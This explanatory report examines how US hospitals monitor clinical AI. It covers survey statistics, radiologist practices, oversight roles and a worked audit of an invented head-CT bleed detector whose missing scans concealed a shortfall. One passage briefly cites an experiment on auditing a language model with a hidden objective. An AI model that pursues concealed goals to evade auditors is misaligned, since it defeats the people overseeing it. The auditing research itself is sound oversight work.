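The 58.1% figure is the share of AI-using hospitals that monitored all or most of their models. Huang and colleagues left out "all or most" when they reported it, and Conteh and colleagues then presented it as a share of a national sample of hospitals. A reader could easily conclude that 42% of hospitals monitored nothing, but only about 3% of AI-using hospitals answered "none". Chang and colleagues do not publish that figure, so this estimate is what remains after subtracting the other answers.

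The 18% who did not know whether anyone was monitoring the models are a greater concern, because the association asks for the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology to answer.

The survey had no question about drift, so it cannot support Conteh and colleagues' further claim that most of the hospitals that did monitor lacked continuous drift detection. The survey also cannot show how good the monitoring was, because a single check a month after installation and a live dashboard would both count as "evaluation or monitoring".

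### Where the 47.4% figure probably comes from

Conteh and colleagues attribute the second figure to a 2026 study by Hwang and colleagues, *The landscape of AI implementation in US hospitals*. They call 47.4% a majority, although it is less than half. *AI Implementation in U.S. Hospitals*, a preprint that may be an earlier version of that study, used the association's 2023 data and covered 3,092 hospitals.

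Both of the review's figures appear to count hospitals without any predictive AI as hospitals that failed to evaluate it. Official figures for 2023 show that 66% of hospitals used predictive AI, and 80% of those evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy. That is 53% of all hospitals, which leaves 47%. The same calculation for bias, which 73% of AI-using hospitals evaluated, leaves 52%, close to the review's 51.4%. Among hospitals that used predictive AI, only 20% did not report checking any of their models for accuracy.

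| Hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluated accuracy of all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| Evaluated accuracy of at least some | 80% | 82% |
| Evaluated bias in all or most models | 44% | 57% |
| Evaluated bias in at least some | 73% | 74% |
| Monitored all or most models after implementation | Not asked | 58% |
| Monitored at least some | Not asked | 79% |

Between the two years, hospitals that already evaluated their models began to cover more of them, but few new hospitals started.

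Another study of the 2023 data reached similar figures. According to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health, it found that 61% of hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias. Conteh and colleagues describe the 61% as hospitals that assessed accuracy "but not bias", which cannot be right because the two groups would then not overlap and would add up to 105%.

### Which hospitals monitor most of their models

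The national average hides large differences between types of hospital.

| Type of hospital | Monitored all or most models, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Independent | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 62% |
| Critical access (small and remote) | 47% |
| Not critical access | 61% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 65% |
| Government-owned | 48% |
| Non-profit | 56% |
| For-profit | 81% |

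These categories overlap, since small rural hospitals are more likely to be independent. The high figure among for-profit hospitals may partly reflect shared ownership. A few chains own many of them, so one head-office policy could account for dozens of answers.

Independent hospitals are the least likely to monitor their predictive AI, but they are also much less likely to use it. In 2024, 37% of them did, compared with 86% of hospitals in larger systems. About 23% of all independent hospitals therefore used predictive AI without reporting that they monitored most of it, compared with about 33% of hospitals in systems. Help for small hospitals would reach those with the weakest monitoring but miss most of the hospitals with unmonitored models.

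All these figures are based on hospitals' self-reports. Both analyses gave more weight to the kinds of hospital that responded less often, such as small ones, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this cannot correct for differences the researchers did not measure. If hospitals with good monitoring were more likely to respond, the true rates are lower.

The survey also left out much of the AI that hospitals use. It covered only models that display results in the electronic health record or a connected app, so a bleed detector that sends alerts through separate radiology software might not count. The monitoring question did not cover generative AI, which has since become more common than predictive AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, up from 32% a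 year earlier, mostly to write notes from recorded consultations. The American Hospital Association (2026) has kept its questions on AI adoption and use in this year's questionnaire. It would be useful to add a separate question on monitoring generative AI, with answers that distinguish a one-off check from regular measurement.

### What radiologists say they do

For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists, ten in Europe and six in the United States, between April and June 2024. Most of their AI projects had not yet reached full clinical use. Where someone did monitor the AI, they usually compared its results on past cases with the radiologists' reports by hand. Automated and statistical methods were much less common.

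The radiologists' main complaint was a lack of time and staff. They also found it hard to persuade colleagues to record the AI's errors consistently, because it meant extra work. Patient details were sometimes missing from the imaging data, which made it harder to check for bias. Some vendors could not usefully monitor their own products or explain how hospitals should. Hospitals were also slow to approve sharing data with vendors.

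The sample was small, and all the radiologists had experience of AI or an interest in it. Chow worked for a radiology AI company at the time and already knew nine of them. The interviews are good evidence of what kinds of problems arise, but not of how common they are. Departments with less interest in AI probably monitor it less.

Chow and colleagues also cite a 2022 survey in which 58.4% of 185 respondents did not compare the AI's accuracy with the radiologist's diagnosis. Unlike the 58.1% of hospitals in the American survey, this figure counts people who did not check.

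How long manual comparison takes depends on which cases staff choose. If one comparison takes two minutes, checking all 1,000 monthly head scans at the invented hospital would take 33 hours. Checking the 40 flagged scans and a random 100 of the others would take less than five hours, but would probably find few of the bleeds that the software missed. A hospital could instead use a language model to read every report and have staff review the 16 or so disagreements. The review would take about half an hour, plus time for regular checks on the language model.

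### Obstacles raised at NIST's workshops

Experts at NIST's 2025 workshops described similar problems in other fields. Rao and colleagues quote one participant saying it is "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Others lacked a baseline to compare later results with, or reliable correct answers to judge outputs against.

Participants also warned about two ways of choosing the wrong measure. The streetlight effect is the tendency to study whatever data are easiest to get. A hospital might chart how many scans its software flags because that number is easy to obtain. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people are under pressure to improve it. A department judged on concordance could raise it by encouraging radiologists to agree with the AI.

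Cost was another obstacle. Monitoring requires computing power and trained staff, and human review is especially expensive. One participant said that developers have no incentive to build monitoring features unless customers will pay for them. Another complained that compliance procedures can delay even simple field studies by months.

Logs are often scattered across systems. For the bleed detector, the vendor might hold the time of the alert, while the radiology system holds the report and the patient's medical record holds the later outcome. Unless all three contain the same scan identifier, staff cannot trace a case from alert to outcome. A company may not know which AI tools its employees use if some of them use personal accounts.

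The most worrying gap is in how organisations respond to an alarm. A participant in NIST's workshops said it was unclear what the plan was when monitoring detected an anomaly. NIST collected remarks at the workshops but did not count how many organisations lack such a plan.

### Whether feedback changes what people do

Medical researchers have tested a related idea, called "audit and feedback", for decades. They measure how often clinicians follow recommended practice and then show them the results. The latest Cochrane review of these trials (Ivers and colleagues, 2025) includes 292 studies. Most recipients were doctors, and the feedback most often targeted prescribing and test ordering.

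The median improvement in recommended practice was 2.7 percentage points. The middle half of the results ran from 0 to 8.6 points, so about a quarter of the measured outcomes did not improve or got worse. The average gain was 6.2 points (95% interval 4.1 to 8.2) in an analysis that gave more weight to larger studies.

Suppose radiologists at the invented hospital open 70% of flagged scans within ten minutes, and the hospital starts showing them this figure. The median gain would raise it to 72.7%, so they would open about one more of the month's 40 flagged scans on time. A gain of 8.6 points would add three or four. These gains may be worthwhile if the feedback costs little, but they would not make up for software that had started to miss many more bleeds.

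How clinicians receive their results seems to matter. In the Cochrane review, feedback worked better when performance was low to begin with, when each person received individual results, and when those results were compared with top performers or a set standard. It also worked better when it involved a respected local colleague and a plan of action. These patterns come mostly from comparing different trials, so other differences between the programmes may explain some of them. Many programmes also included training or reminders, so the review does not measure the effect of a display alone.

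The evidence applies more directly to how people use AI, such as whether they respond to alerts or check the outputs, than to the AI system itself. A doctor who learns that they are over-prescribing can prescribe less the next day, but a radiologist who learns that the bleed detector has deteriorated cannot retrain it. The hospital has to limit the software's use, turn it off or persuade the vendor to fix it.

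The effect of monitoring AI could therefore be much larger than 2.7 points or close to zero. If a faulty update causes ten missed bleeds a month, returning to the previous version removes the whole problem at once, but the dashboard may change nothing if nobody at the hospital has the power to do that. So trials that compare hospitals with and without a dashboard should record what staff did after each alarm, as well as whether average performance improved.

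### Who can restrict or stop a system

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, propose a framework for human oversight that treats monitoring and intervention as a single job. It has three layers. Real-time oversight corrects individual outputs, systemic oversight looks for patterns over many cases, and compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. In one of the paper's examples, software that detects bleeding on head CT scans, the roles are as follows.

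| Role | What the person or group looks at | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | The AI output for one patient | Overrides a wrong output and corrects the report |
| Clinical safety officer | Patterns of false alarms and misses | Assesses the clinical and operational impact |
| Radiology governance committee | Risks to groups of patients | Limits the AI to certain groups |
| Clinical lead | Uses of the AI affected by the problem | Suspends those uses, tells the digital health team and reports to the vendor |

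For an intervention to succeed, the framework also requires the person responsible to have the authority and skills to act, an accurate understanding of the situation and the willingness to accept the consequences. The action must also be practical. A clinical lead may be allowed to suspend the software but have no way of doing so at night, or may hesitate because the department no longer has enough staff to work without it.

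Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do so. In the American hospital survey, 74% of hospitals using AI reported in 2024 that more than one person or group was accountable for evaluating their models, and a quarter named four. Several evaluators can help, since one may notice what another overlooks. But the survey had no question about who could turn a model off, and four accountable groups might each expect another to do it. Gaube and colleagues found this risk with only two overseers when they applied their framework to a hiring system.

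The radiology example does not set time limits. If the odds of a miss double at the invented hospital, its software misses about three more bleeds a month. The alarm would already have taken more than three months to arrive, and a committee that meets monthly could let the extra misses continue for another four weeks. Letting one person on duty restrict the system immediately, with the committee reviewing that decision later, would be safer. The committee could then decide when to restore normal use, which is less urgent and requires more evidence.

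Turning the software off is not always the safest response either. With its miss rate doubled, the bleed detector would still flag about 29 of the hospital's 36 monthly bleeds. If the hospital switched it off, all 36 would wait in the ordinary queue. Less drastic measures might work better:

- return to the previous version
- stop using the software on scans from the affected scanner
- tell radiologists not to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance
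- have someone quickly review unflagged scans from the emergency department

If the software runs on the vendor's servers, the hospital may be unable to restore an older version itself, so the contract should state who will do it and how quickly. Staff should also rehearse suspending the software, because an untested procedure may fail when they need it.

The framework began at a seminar of specialists from several fields. Gaube and colleagues tested its template by filling it in for four situations. They found unclear roles and hidden dependencies, but did not measure whether the framework reduces harm. It is most useful for finding gaps in a hospital's plan before an alarm occurs.

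### How missing records can hide a failure

A person with the power to stop a system still needs accurate figures, so an audit should begin with a count of cases that does not depend on the dashboard. A hospital's auditor could use scanner logs or billing records. A chatbot company's auditor could use the number of requests its servers handled, and an auditor of a driverless car fleet could use odometer readings.

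Suppose the invented hospital requires its software to flag at least 85% of reported bleeds. Over three months, the dashboard shows 2,850 head scans and 90 reported bleeds. The software flagged 81 of those bleeds, or 90%, so the hospital appears to have met its standard.

The scanner logs, however, list 3,000 head scans. The auditor finds that the other 150 came from the emergency department, where an update to the scanner had changed its file format. The bleed detector could not read the new files and returned no results. The monitoring software creates a record only when there is an AI result, so none of these scans reached the dashboard. Radiologists reported bleeds in 18 of the 150.

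| | Head scans | Reported bleeds | Flagged bleeds | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the dashboard | 2,850 | 90 | 81 | 90% |
| Missing from it | 150 | 18 | 0 | 0% |
| All scans | 3,000 | 108 | 81 | 75% |

The records were 95% complete, but the missing 5% contained a sixth of the bleeds. The software had actually flagged 75% of all bleeds, with a 95% interval of about 66–82%, so it had clearly failed to meet the 85% standard.

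Sometimes an auditor cannot recover the AI results for missing cases. It is still possible to calculate the best and worst outcomes. If the dashboard shows f flagged bleeds out of b, and m more bleeds are missing from it, the true share flagged lies between these limits:

lowest = f ÷ (b + m)

highest = (f + m) ÷ (b + m)

Here the limits are 81 ÷ 108 = 75% and 99 ÷ 108 = 92%. Because the range includes values below 85%, the hospital could not claim to have met its standard, even if the missing results were never explained.

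Assess-AI's report on missing data helps guard against such gaps. An outside count of scans is still necessary, because a scan that never entered the system might also be missing from the report.

### Checking the labels

The auditor should next check whether the reported diagnoses are right. Two radiologists could reread a sample of the scans without seeing the AI result or the original report, and a third could settle their disagreements. The auditor should choose the sample, because department staff could leave out awkward cases, deliberately or not.

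It would be better to reread all 90 reported bleeds, every false alarm, and a random sample of the scans that both the software and the original radiologist called clear. A simple random sample of all scans would be inefficient because bleeds are rare. With 29 false alarms, the group that both called clear contains 2,731 scans. If rereading 500 of these revealed one missed bleed, the best estimate for the whole group would be five or six, with a 95% interval extending to about 30. Five more missed bleeds would lower the share of bleeds that the software flagged over the three months from 75% to 72%.

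At three minutes a scan, each reader would need about 31 hours to read the 619 scans in this sample. That is too much work to do every month, but reasonable once a year for a system whose errors can be fatal.

### Versions, formulas and subgroups

An auditor can check the version history by comparing the version recorded for each case with the vendor's list of releases and the hospital's installation log. If the vendor installed an update on 10 February but the records show the old version until 1 March, the dashboard will count nearly three weeks of the new version's results as the old one's. The check should also cover changes to alarm thresholds, the dashboard's formulas, and any language model that labels reports.

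The auditor should then recalculate the published figures from the stored records, using the written definitions and new code, because rerunning the hospital's own code would repeat any mistakes in it. This can expose mismatches like the one in the FAMOS paper's figures on image quality. The auditor should also list every case the hospital excluded, with the reason, because exclusions can change a result as much as a mistake in arithmetic.

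The auditor should check separately how complete the data are for each subgroup. If staff filled in the patient's age for 95% of adults but only 60% of children, a good result for children might come from an unrepresentative sample. The auditor should also publish the number of cases in each group. If there were only ten bleeds in children and the software flagged them all, its true miss rate for children could still be as high as 26%. The dashboard should then show that there is too little evidence, instead of a green light.

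An audit can also test the monitoring from end to end. The auditor could feed in stored scans with known misses, clearly separated from real patients' records, and check whether the dashboard registers the misses, the alarm reaches the right person and that person responds within the agreed time. Another test is to check the log of past alarms for written responses. If the dashboard gave six alarms in a year and only two have a written response, the hospital has a problem that cannot be seen in its performance figures.

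### Keeping records long enough

The hospital can do these checks only if it has kept the data. Suppose an audit covering 2027 runs from April to June 2028. The hospital would need to keep its January 2027 records for about 18 months, three times the minimum that the EU's AI Act sets for logs. The FAMOS study lost some of its results during the project because its platform kept raw data for only 30 days.

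The hospital also has to keep more than monthly totals, which are enough to redraw a chart but not to find missing cases or relabel scans. The auditor needs the individual records, the images and reports in the sample, the software versions, and the code and definitions behind each figure. If a language model labelled the reports, the hospital should also keep the exact instructions and the model's answers.

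Longer storage increases the risk to patients' privacy. A hospital could reduce that risk by replacing names with codes, storing the key that links them separately, and setting a fixed date after the audit to delete the records. It should not keep only a preselected sample of records, because the auditor needs the complete list of cases to judge whether a sample is fair.

### Access and independence

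An auditor who sees only a summary can check little more than its arithmetic. Rao and colleagues describe an experiment in which teams tried to discover a language model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on access to samples of the training data, and the team without that access failed. A hospital's auditor will need the original records and the freedom to choose which ones to examine, but will rarely need a model's training data.

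Privacy and trade secrets are reasons to limit copying, but they do not justify refusing all access. The auditor can work inside the hospital's network and take away only the results. Vendors can show their release logs under a confidentiality agreement. Some contracts and privacy laws may still prevent a company from sharing its logs, so customers should settle the auditor's rights before they buy the system.

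An auditor's independence depends on who chooses, pays and can dismiss them. A vendor should not audit its own product, and the team that runs a dashboard should not be the only one to check it. One participant in the NIST workshops asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when compliance failures were so common. In 2026 an outside review found gaps in a leading AI laboratory's monitoring of its own systems.

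An outside auditor can have conflicts of interest as well. It may find too many faults in the hospital's dashboard if it hopes to sell a new one, or too few if it wants to be hired again. Hospitals can reduce these pressures by having the board, rather than the department under review, choose the auditor, by changing auditors every few years, and by agreeing in advance to publish the findings. Small hospitals could audit one another, which would cost less, but they may be lenient if they expect to swap roles the next year.

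### What the law requires

Few organisations have to submit to such an audit. In American healthcare, the main incentives come from voluntary schemes. In June 2026 the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, launched a certification for the responsible use of AI. According to HIT Consultant, the certification's standards cover the monitoring and validation of safety performance, along with governance, data management, bias and training. A certificate could show that a hospital has a monitoring process, but it would be weak evidence that a particular figure is accurate unless the assessors also recalculated the figure and looked for missing cases.

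The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) that a new Illinois law is the first in the United States to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI models, the most capable ones, starting in 2028. Annual audits can compare one year's records with the next and check whether a developer has fixed earlier problems. They can't replace continuous monitoring, because a faulty update could cause harm for months before the next audit.

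The Illinois requirement applies to large developers of frontier models, not to a hospital that uses a bleed detector or a small company that builds a mental-health chatbot on someone else's model. Those organisations can still write an audit into their contracts. A hospital could start with the easiest check, comparing the number of scans on its dashboard with the number in its scanner logs. In the invented case, that comparison would have revealed the 150 missing scans before anyone reread an image.
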